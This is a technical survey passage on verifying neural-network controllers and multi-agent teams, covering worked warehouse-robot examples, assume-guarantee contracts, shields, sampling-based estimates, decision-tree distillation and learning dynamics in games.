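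### From one decision to many

The ACAS Xu proofs cover single pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. To determine this, a verifier has to examine the closed loop, in which each action changes the next input.

Errors in the bounds can then build up. Suppose a warehouse robot tries to park on a mark. It starts x metres from the mark, with x between −1 and 1, and at each step its network halves the distance:

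new x = x − ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x)

Plain interval bounds allow the correction to be anything from −½ to ½, whatever the value of x. They therefore give [−1.5, 1.5] for the new position, which includes cases where the robot corrects in the wrong direction. The next step starts from this wider range and widens it again. Bounds that track the dependence on x within each step give [−0.75, 0.75], which is still wider than the true range of [−0.5, 0.5].

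| Steps | True maximum distance (m) | Bound tracking x | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 58 |

If there is a shelf two metres from the mark, the interval check becomes inconclusive at the second step, even though the robot only moves closer to the mark. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini report the same weakness in methods for real control systems. The over-approximation grows with the number of steps, and the splitting needed to limit it comes to require a lot of computation. Checks over many steps also have no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to say which method is best.

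Sometimes checking a single step is enough. The better bounds show that a robot within one metre of the mark will be within 0.75 metres after one step. That is still within one metre, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the robot can never reach the shelf.

Safety certificates extend this idea to more complicated systems. A certificate describes a set of safe states that the system never leaves. It can be a neural network, which a verifier then has to check. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 problems of this kind, finding six certificates valid and six faulty. The systems were small, and their states were described by two to six numbers.

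Two tools also solved all 80 problems about whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Those problems replaced the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate it, so the proofs cover only that approximation.

### Attention and memory

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) traces the difficulty to attention, which sets how much each piece of the input affects the others. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. A ReLU network becomes linear once the verifier has settled whether each ReLU is on or off, so the verifier can then treat it exactly. Splitting the range of x more finely brings linear bounds closer to a product such as x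 · x, but they never match it because the product is curved over every interval.

The competition included 200 problems on two small image transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The overall winner solved 123. The tool ACT reported that all 200 were safe, but the problems' creators had removed nearly every problem with a known bad input, so the set offered almost no way to detect a tool that wrongly declares networks safe.

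*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the predicted next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the text change by up to 0.002. The method certified 20 of 50 samples. It relies on a safety margin that the researchers doubled because a smaller one had let errors through, so the result is not a strict proof.

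Such a result also has no clear meaning for language, because a small change to the numbers that represent a sentence may not correspond to any other sentence. One set of competition problems therefore used a box drawn around the numerical representations of each sentence's real paraphrases. The tools had to prove that a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box, and the two leading tools solved all 1,080 problems. But a paraphrase that nobody thought of could fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

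Memory causes a different problem. A recurrent network carries its memory from one step to the next in a list of numbers called its hidden state. Suppose robot A's hidden state contains two numbers, one recording that B has entered the aisle and the other that B has left. A verifier that allows every combination of values for these numbers will include the case where B has left without entering. If the network behaves badly in that case, the verifier reports a violation that could never happen.

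To rule out such cases, the verifier needs to know what hidden states can arise, which depends on the robot's surroundings and earlier actions. According to Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, existing methods either divide the hidden state into a limited number of cases or assume that the surroundings follow known rules. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state. The same problem arises with transformers, which have no hidden state but read a history of varying length directly. The survey's definition of safety for a cooperating team applies the hidden-state check to each agent separately.

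## From verified agents to a verified team

Suppose a verifier could find every memory state that each warehouse robot can reach. Marzari and colleagues define verification for a cooperating team on this basis. Agent i has a policy fᵢ that turns its memory hᵢ and current observation oᵢ into an action, and Y is the set of forbidden outputs. The team violates its specification if at least one agent can reach a memory state from which it acts wrongly:

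violation ⇔ fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) ∈ Y for some agent i and some reachable memory hᵢ

This makes verification much less work. Ten robots need ten separate checks, which can run at the same time, and nobody has to model their joint states. Marzari and colleagues write that the worst-performing agent then determines the safety of the whole team. But they say it is an open question when checks on single agents are enough to guarantee that a team is safe. Such checks are not always enough for the two robots in the aisle.

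### Two correct robots that crash

Suppose both robots follow the rule "enter if I arrived first". Each robot messages the other when it reaches its end of the aisle, and the message takes up to a second to arrive. If a robot has no record of an earlier arrival, it drives in at once. Otherwise it waits until the other robot reports that it has left.

A arrives at noon and B arrives 0.4 seconds later, while A's message is still on its way. Neither robot has a record of the other, so both drive in and collide.

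The engineers had checked that neither robot would go when its memory recorded that the other had arrived earlier. Neither robot can reach a memory state from which it does that, so the team has no violation under the definition above.

A stricter check that forbids a robot to go whenever the other might also be going would prevent a robot working alone from ever using the aisle. When B arrives, its memory is the same as it would be if A were on the far side of the warehouse, so the check would forbid B to enter whenever it has heard nothing. The check would also raise false alarms. If B's policy always lets A go first, the pair is safe, but a check that looks only at A would still flag it.

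A small change to the rule solves the problem. Each robot waits one second after arriving and then compares arrival times, with A going first in a tie. The earlier robot's message has then had at least a second to reach the later robot before the later robot decides, so the later robot waits. This works only if the two clocks agree and every message arrives within a second. If A's message takes 1.5 seconds, B decides 1.4 seconds after noon with no record of A, and they crash again. Checking either robot's policy would not reveal this, because the fault is in the radio link.

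### Which requirements split

Some requirements on a team can be split into a separate requirement for each robot. With two robots, A and B, this works if combining A's part of any acceptable joint action with B's part of any other always gives an acceptable result. Engineers can then give each robot its own list of permitted actions and check the robots separately. A speed limit can be split this way, but collision avoidance can't, because "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes" are both safe, and combining them can make both robots go.

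*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that splitting such a requirement anyway can rule out the team's best option. In its example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. The team's reward is highest when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0, and the team gets a lower reward.

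Some requirements don't split into single agents but do split into pairs:

| Requirement | What the engineers have to check |
|---|---|
| No robot exceeds walking pace | Each robot |
| No two robots collide | Each pair, allowing for the effect of other robots |
| At least one robot is always charged | The whole team |
| The robots never all wait for one another | The whole team |

In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) take each pair of agents and work backwards from a collision to find the relative positions that could lead to one. They ran this on systems of up to ten agents, where ten agents form 45 pairs. There are far fewer pairs than joint states, but a third agent can complicate the argument. If it makes agent A swerve, A may hit agent B, even though A and B would have passed each other safely on their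 own.

Checking each pair of agents can't rule out deadlock in the whole team. If three robots meet where three aisles join, and each gives way to the robot on its right, any two of them would get through, because only one would have the other on its right. But all three together would wait forever, because each has another robot on its right.

### Promises between agents

The classical remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour, which it must keep as long as the assumption holds. The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, meaning that component C guarantees G under assumption A. For the aisle, the engineers could prove three statements:

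1. B stays out until A is through, whatever A does.
2. If B stays out until A is through, then A gets through without a crash.
3. If A gets through, then B gets through without a crash.

Together these prove that both robots get through safely. Each proof involves one robot's policy and a short statement about the other robot, so nobody has to analyse the two neural networks together. If the warehouse replaces B with another manufacturer's robot, the engineers only have to prove B's statements again for the new robot.

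The order of the statements matters. Suppose the engineers had instead proved "if B gets through, A gets through" and "if A gets through, B gets through". Both statements are true of two robots that always wait, so proving them doesn't show that either robot ever gets through.

Circular promises, in which each robot relies on the other's, can work for safety. If each robot keeps its promise at the next step as long as the other has kept its own so far, neither can be the first to break one. But the promises must also together imply the requirement. If each robot promises only not to enter while the other is inside, both can keep that promise and still crash by entering at the same moment.

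Adalat and colleagues automate both parts of this check. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. Their algorithm first checks that the promises together imply the safety requirement. Then, in each state, it looks for a list of permitted actions for each agent, such that every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises and leads to a state that also has such lists. It discards states with no suitable lists and repeats the search until there are no more to discard. This resembles the backward algorithm for ATL, except that each agent must be able to choose from its own list without consulting the others. In the aisle, A's list at the start could be "go or wait" and B's just "wait".

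If the starting state survives, no combination of permitted actions ever breaks the requirement. A shield, a component that blocks any action not on the list, can enforce this whatever the agent's neural network outputs, so the proof does not require analysing the network.

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six tasks. In three of them, including a robot warehouse, no separate safety rules for each agent could work regardless of what the other agents did. In another of these three, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always be able to get back, so it can enter only if it can rely on the others to stay on their plates. The contract therefore commits both of them to staying.

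The method needs a finite model of the task, and each agent must work out its current list from its own observations. A robot that receives messages late can only use a list that is safe despite the delay. The search for contracts covered only very short formulas, so it may have missed a contract that would let the team perform better.

### Estimating which memories lead to mistakes

Even when a requirement splits, someone still has to find the memory states each agent can reach. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them by sampling. Their method, RNN-ProVe, works in three steps:

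1. During training, it records the agent's memory together with the state of the environment at that moment.
2. It trains a classifier on these records to predict whether a given memory could arise in a given state.
3. For a state the engineers want to check, it generates random memories, discards those the classifier rejects, and runs the policy on the rest. The result is the share of these memories from which the agent acts wrongly.

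The classifier makes the estimate much more accurate. In a small navigation task, an exhaustive calculation showed that 1.44% of reachable memories led to a violation. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42%, but sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%, because most random memories could never arise.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With N independent samples, the chance that the measured share is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep this chance below δ, the method needs

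N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, this is ln(4000)/0.0008, or about 10,368 samples. Marzari and Marchesini give 10,362 in their version of this example, but they print ln(2000), which would give 9,501. The total error margin is larger than ε because it also allows for the classifier's mistakes.

N does not depend on the size of the network, so the method is fast. Higher precision requires many more samples, though. Reducing ε from 0.02 to 0.001 raises N to about 4.1 million, which makes the method poorly suited to rare failures.

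The table gives the results with the most samples, at a stated confidence of 99%. Each run of RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds.

| Task | Memories leading to a violation | Error margin (points) | Exhaustive calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 1.42% | 1.0 | 1.44% in 223 seconds |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 13.37% | 1.05 | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 grid | 0.79% | 2.61 | no answer in 45 minutes |
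| Box pushing, 10 × 10 grid | 1.18% | 1.76 | not available |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 grid | 1.73% | 2.12 | not available |

In the box-pushing tasks, two agents have to push a large box together. The true share could be from zero to 2.94% on the smaller grid and from zero to 3.85% on the larger one, so these results don't establish that the agents ever make a mistake from a memory they could really have.

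The classifier's errors could explain the violations. On the smaller grid, it kept 41,061 of a million random memories. Its measured error rate was 0.05% for one of the two agents. If it wrongly accepted that share of the million, it would have kept 500 impossible memories, or 1.2% of those it kept. The published margin is based on the classifier's errors as a share of all memories instead of those it kept, so it is probably too narrow.

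The team result is also the higher of the two agents' error rates, although the definition counts a violation if at least one agent errs. The higher rate is therefore only a lower limit for the team. If each agent erred in 1.18% of cases, at least one of them could err in up to 2.36%.

The requirement is that both agents must push when they are in front of the box, so an engineer can check each agent's decision separately. But neither agent can move the box alone, so both could pass this check and still never move it if they never arrive at the same time.

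These percentages, like the share of bad inputs to a single network, don't measure how often failures occur in use, because some memories arise far more often than others. A warehouse robot that acts wrongly given 1% of its possible memories might do so every day or never. Also, the classifier learns from memories that arose in training, so a new partner or a worker who behaves differently could produce memories it has never seen.

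### Replacing networks with decision trees

Another option is to replace each network with something a model checker can read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this for simulated drones that work together to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. The drones coordinate with a vocabulary of 128 learned messages. For each drone, the researchers collected 100,000 examples of its network's decisions and fitted a decision tree to them. In teams of five, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new cases.

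The fixed vocabulary helped the trees match the drones' decisions. Drones that exchanged continuous numbers did the task almost as well, but the trees matched only about 85% of their decisions.

Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, and checked 18 PCTL properties. The five-drone team satisfied 16 of them, including all five safety properties. The chance of any collision during a 200-step episode was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The team did not capture all three targets as often as required, and the drones did not specialise enough in different roles.

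A model of all five drones together would have been too large, so the researchers used pairs. The chance that any two drones collide is at most the sum of the chances for each pair:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

This inequality always holds, but each term has to be correct. Each pair of drones reacts to the positions and messages of the other three, so the pair's model has to describe these too. Farooq and Iqbal modelled them using statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. The assume-guarantee rules for probabilistic systems that Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues published in 2010 could replace these statistics with proven guarantees. Farooq and Iqbal suggest this as a future improvement.

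Farooq and Iqbal make a mistake in allowing for error in these statistics. They put the error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error could reach 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. They write that this still leaves the collision probability well below 1%, but adding 1.68 points to their estimate of 0.41% for seven drones gives 2.09%. Even for five drones, with ten pairs, the collision probability could reach 1.1%.

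Guaranteeing the 1% limit for seven drones would require an error below about 0.028 points per pair. The 0.08 figure is how much the collision estimate changed with half as many simulated episodes, so it is not a strict limit either.

The trees also differ from the networks that would fly the drones. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if a tree and a network differ in a share ε of decisions over H steps, the network's collision probability is at most Hε higher than the tree's. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the limit is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. Guaranteeing a collision probability below 1% this way would require the trees to differ from the networks in at most 3.5 decisions per 100,000.

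The researchers therefore tested the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Requirement | Trees, by model checking | Networks, by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance kept throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
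| All three targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures agree closely, which is useful evidence, but for the networks this evidence comes only from tests in which the drones started at random positions, as they did in training. The model checker's calculations apply to the trees, and only if the statistics about the other drones are accurate.

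### Networks that perceive and rules that decide

Verification is easier if the network is only part of the agent. In a neural-symbolic agent, a neural network interprets what the agent perceives and ordinary program code chooses the action. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, verify such agents without replacing their networks.

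Their test case has two aircraft, each with a collision-avoidance system whose neural network advises the pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the advice. Initially, the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other's altitude and will meet horizontally in 25 seconds.

The method turns the whole encounter into linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU and each choice. A solver then searches for values that satisfy them all but break the specification. If there are none, the specification holds. The translation is exact, so it leaves no gap like the one between trees and networks. However, the aircraft's movements have to be simple enough to write in this form.

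The computation required grows quickly with the length of time checked. If each pilot has two possible accelerations, there are four joint choices every second, which gives 1,024 sequences after five seconds and more than a million after ten. Each network has 315 ReLUs, so a single ten-second sequence involves 6,300 of them. The method also needs a fixed time limit, because the problem is undecidable without one.

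Akintunde and colleagues check two versions of the safety requirement. The stronger version requires the first pilot to have a choice that works whatever the second pilot does, while the weaker requires only that the first pilot have a safe reply to each choice by the second. In a warehouse with two parallel aisles, for example, robot B can block either one. Whichever aisle B blocks, robot A can take the other. But if both robots must choose at the same moment, no choice by A is sure to work.

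Other researchers have extended this approach to larger teams and agents with memory. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) treats the number of agents as a variable, so a proof need not be repeated for each team size. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers agents that remember earlier observations.

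If A chooses an aisle at random, it gets through with probability one half even if B is trying to stop it. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM by Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues, calculates guarantees of this kind. Suppose A can back out and try again whenever B blocks it, and let v be the probability of success A can guarantee with its remaining attempts. One more attempt raises this to (1 + v)/2, since A succeeds at once half the time and otherwise still has probability v of succeeding. With no attempts v is 0, so the guaranteed probability is 1/2 with one attempt, 3/4 with two and 7/8 with three. PRISM-games repeats a similar calculation for every state of a game until the values converge.

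As Farooq and Iqbal point out, PRISM-games needs an explicit model of the game and cannot take a learned policy directly as input. Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues have since extended the method to games in which agents perceive through neural networks and decide by explicit rules. Many current agents don't have this structure, because a single network turns their observations directly into actions.

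### Testing for coordination failures

When a team is too complex to verify, engineers can still search for situations in which it fails. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) does this by comparing the agents' reward predictions. Agents trained on a shared reward should predict roughly the same total reward from the same situation. If one predicts 100 and another predicts 20, at least one is wrong, and their actions may be about to conflict.

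The method, called DisQ, measures this disagreement at the start of an episode. It takes each agent's highest Q-value, meaning the reward the agent expects from its best action, and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ | max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ |

DisQ runs a test only if D(s) exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about one starting situation in ten qualifies. Calculating D(s) does not require running the episode, so DisQ can discard unpromising tests with almost no computation.

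Gross and colleagues tried DisQ with two ways of generating tests in four simulated environments. One picks starting situations at random, and the other uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the situations that led to the lowest rewards. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in the range of the worst 5% under random testing.

DisQ worked best in a task where one agent knows the destination but cannot move, and has to guide another agent there by sending messages. When the two agents had trained with separate networks, the results were:

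| Method | Episodes run | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

In other tasks, DisQ helped less or not at all. When three agents with a shared network had to spread out over three landmarks, only 3.4% of the random tests selected by DisQ failed, which is worse than choosing at random. DisQ also made no useful difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, because the starting positions have little effect on the outcome.

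Many failures also show no disagreement at the start. When two agents with separate networks had to cover two landmarks, only 22% of the failures began with a large enough disagreement. In another 60%, it appeared later in the episode, and in the remaining 18% it never did.

A low reward does not always mean that the agents failed to coordinate, since one of them may have acted badly. Gross and colleagues checked how often agents collided in the two-landmark task. Agents with separate networks collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others. So failures by their measure are linked to poor coordination, but about half of them involved no collision.

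This filter would have missed the two warehouse robots that crashed while they were learning. Their estimates were identical, so D(s) was zero and DisQ would have skipped that test.

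## Agents that keep learning after release

The engineers froze both warehouse robots' policies before proving that the two never crash. Under those policies, A goes first and B enters only once A is through. Suppose B's manufacturer then switches B's learning rule back on. B gets no reward while it waits, so it eventually tries entering early, and the robots crash if A is still inside. The proof is still correct, but it covers a policy that B no longer follows.

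Nobody changed A, yet A has lost its guarantee too. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, express this non-stationarity as an inequality. Let Jᵢ be the total reward that agent i can expect, πᵢ its own frozen policy, and π₋ᵢ and π′₋ᵢ everyone else's policies before and after an update. Then, in general,

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≠ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ)

The same applies to the probability of a crash, or to any other property that depends on what the others do.

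Some proofs still hold after a partner's update. If A always stays out until B is through, A will never crash, whatever B learns, although it may wait forever. A proof that assumes only that B keeps certain promises, such as staying out until A is through, holds after any update that keeps those promises.

### What a proof could cover

If an agent keeps learning after release, engineers could try to prove something about its current policy, about every policy its learning rule could produce, or about the policy it converges to.

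A proof about the current policy uses the methods for frozen policies and expires at the next update.

Engineers have to analyse the learning rule itself to cover every policy it could produce. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) defines a learning rule as a function from everything the agent has experienced to a probability distribution over policies. When the two robots in the aisle learned by trial and error, each correction moved an estimate part of the way toward a reward between −10 and 1, so an engineer can prove that no estimate ever leaves that range. But the robots' experience still determines whether they rank going above waiting, so both can learn to go, which is how they crashed. A learning rule flexible enough to be useful can usually reach some unsafe policy, so a guarantee of safety under every policy it could produce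 normally has to come from a component outside the policy.

A proof about the limit of learning would show that the agents eventually settle on a joint policy that meets the specification. It would not cover how they behave before then, and they may never settle.

### A game where learning leads away from equilibrium

In one very simple game, one player picks a number x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other picks y and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose both players repeatedly take a small step of size η in the direction that improves their own payoff fastest:

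new x = x − ηy
new y = y + ηx

Squaring both and adding them gives

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

So each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, that is a factor of 1.01 per step and about 2.7 over 100 steps. The players slowly spiral away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

The players' average position is much closer to the equilibrium than their actual positions are. One trip around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps. If the players start at a distance of 1 from it, they finish the trip at 1.37, but their average position along the way is only 0.06 from the equilibrium.

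A small change to the learning rule, called "optimistic" learning, makes the players converge. Each player predicts the next gradient from recent ones, here by replacing the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The table shows the distance from equilibrium, starting from 1, with η = 0.1.

| Steps | Ordinary gradient | Optimistic gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
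| 200 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 12 | 0.08 |

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^−1/4) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) covers zero-sum games of this type in which the players' choices are bounded. Its algorithm converges even if each player sees only the payoff from the choice it made. The gap to equilibrium shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) after T rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

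### Why no simple rule always reaches equilibrium

Most encounters between robots are not zero-sum, and *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) covers games in general. It calls a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most real agents fit this description, since a robot has no access to the reward function of another manufacturer's robot. The paper proves that no uncoupled process can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium, even if it only has to work in games with a single equilibrium.

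One version of their proof uses three players with two options each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 differently from player 3, and player 3 differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses at random, picking each option with probability 1/2.

1. Suppose player 1 drifts to choosing the first option 52% of the time. A small change to player 3's payoffs creates a second game, in which the equilibrium has player 1 at 52% and the others at 50%.
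2. A process that converges in the second game must leave player 1 at rest at that point.
3. Player 1's adjustments do not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 52% in the original game while the others are at 50%.
4. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3, so nobody corrects their own drift. The growth rates of small deviations from equilibrium then add up to zero. Stability would require all of them to be negative, which is impossible.

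The theorem assumes that strategies change smoothly in continuous time, without randomness, and that each change depends only on the current strategies. It also requires small errors near equilibrium to die out exponentially. Relaxing these assumptions can make convergence possible. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that if a game has an equilibrium without randomised strategies, players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach one. Uncoupled processes also converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games.

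*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presents games in which no learning process converges to the Nash equilibria, even if every player knows everyone's payoffs. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that the proof uses a strict definition of convergence and a game with numerical coincidences that almost no game has. Games without those coincidences have convergent processes. One such process picks an equilibrium and moves straight toward it, but this requires computing the equilibrium first, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a convergent process had steps that were always quick to compute, there would also be a fast way to find equilibria. The conjecture was open in February 2026.

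### Chaos

Learners that don't converge may circle predictably, as in the xy game, or behave chaotically. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Each player gradually uses a move more often if it does better than the player's average, and less often if it does worse. In the limit of very small steps, this gives the replicator equations:

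rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff)

Here xᵢ is how often the player chooses move i. When ties paid nothing, every simulated run was regular. Some starting points led to chaos once each tie paid one player a small amount at the other's expense. With a tie worth 0.25, a tiny difference between two starting points could double about every 14 units of time. Regular and chaotic starting points lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance whether a given one would lead to chaos. The players' average payoffs over time were still the same as in equilibrium.

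This was a simulation of one game, so it doesn't show how common chaos is. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, analysed games with random payoffs and many possible actions. They found that in these games, the range of learning parameters that lead to a stable outcome shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. Real games don't have random payoffs, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large fleet of learners will reach a stable outcome.

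Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that the replicator equations can imitate almost any smoothly changing system. They show how to construct a two-player game in which the learners follow such a system to any chosen accuracy for any chosen length of time. One of their games has 11 actions per player and reproduces the Lorenz equations, the standard example of chaos. The theorem lets the designer choose the payoffs and use as many actions as needed, so it doesn't imply that the robots in the aisle will behave chaotically. But it does rule out a general theory that predicts what learners will do from the learning rule alone, so engineers who want to prove something about the limit have to use facts about their particular game.

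Chaos can arise even when everyone's interests are closely aligned. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a large population choosing between two routes that slow down as they fill up. The average traffic on each route still converges to its equilibrium value, but the travellers are worse off.

For example, suppose a share q of a large robot fleet takes aisle 1, where the delay is q/2, and the rest take aisle 2, where the delay is (1 − q)/2. In equilibrium, half the fleet takes each aisle and the average delay is 0.25. If the robots adapt too quickly, q can alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Each aisle still carries half the traffic on average, but 80% of the robots are in the crowded aisle at any given time, so the average delay is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34.

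### What learners can guarantee on average

There are strong positive results about averages. They use the idea of regret, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines for n rounds as

regret = (total payoff of the best single action − total payoff received) / n

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, by always playing the best single action against the moves the others actually made. Some learning rules bring regret toward zero over time whatever the other players do. One of them, exponential weights, chooses actions at random, favoring those that would have paid more so far. With k actions and payoffs that vary over a range of h, its expected regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). This bound applies to the learning rule, so it still holds as the policy changes.

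Either of the two robots can score 0 by always waiting, so a robot with no regret must average at least 0. It loses 10 in each crash and gains 1 each time it passes through alone, so it needs at least ten solo passes for every crash. The other robot needs ten as well, which makes at least 20 solo passes per crash. The robots therefore crash in at most one round out of 21, even if their learning is chaotic.

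That is far too many crashes for a warehouse. Raising the penalty for a crash to 500,000 would lower the limit below one in a million. But the regret bound grows with the range of payoffs, so the robots would need about 700 billion rounds to bring it down to 1, and the guarantee does not prevent crashes during those rounds.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, found a learning rule that keeps each player's total regret below a fixed limit however long they play, provided every player uses the rule and sees the reward each of its actions would have earned. Regret per round over n rounds therefore falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The proven limit includes a factor of (N + 1)²¹ for N players, which is about 10 billion for two players, though the researchers did not try to reduce it.

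A stricter measure is swap regret. An agent has swap regret if it would have earned more by replacing every use of one action with another. When no player has swap regret, Hartline explains, their record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices can be linked as if by a traffic light. For example, a light at the aisle could send A first half the time and B first the other half. A robot told to go would know that the other was waiting, and a robot told to wait would know that the other was going, so neither would gain by disobeying. Learners can reach correlated equilibria without knowing each other's payoffs, which Hart and Mas-Colell proved impossible for Nash equilibria under their assumptions. But one of the robots' correlated equilibria has a crash every 21 rounds.

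### The case for learning in use

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing every policy, the usual practice, is often a mistake, even though it would avoid these problems. They are discussing systems that still receive a reward signal in use and whose surroundings are too complex for training to cover. The agent's actions change those surroundings, and conditions, goals and the situations it meets also change over time, so a frozen policy gets worse until someone retrains it.

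One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on users' reactions and collect the data for the next version within 1.5 to 2 hours of releasing the current one. This training cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. Another example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, which learns from live results and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

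A bad code suggestion wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time and a poor match makes a passenger wait longer, so neither example shows that a machine that can injure people should learn while in use. In reply to the safety objection, Behdin and colleagues point out that a frozen policy can also become unsafe as conditions change. This is a reason to update policies, but engineers can check an update before releasing it. Cursor Tab itself relies on a rapid series of releases.

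In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that a lifelong learning agent should have, including the ability to keep old skills while learning new ones. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has shown all ten. One property includes weighing risks, but none requires a guarantee that the agent stays safe while it learns.

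### Keeping a learning agent safe

Shields offer the most direct protection. They block unsafe actions no matter which policy the agent is following, so their guarantee holds for every policy the agent could learn.

A central shield receives the full state and every agent's proposed action. In the aisle, if both robots propose going, the shield can hold B back. It needs a fast, reliable connection to every robot. Decentralised shields avoid this need by giving each robot its own list of permitted actions, as Adalat and colleagues' contracts do. But every robot must know its current list and keep to it, so a visiting robot without a shield would break the guarantee.

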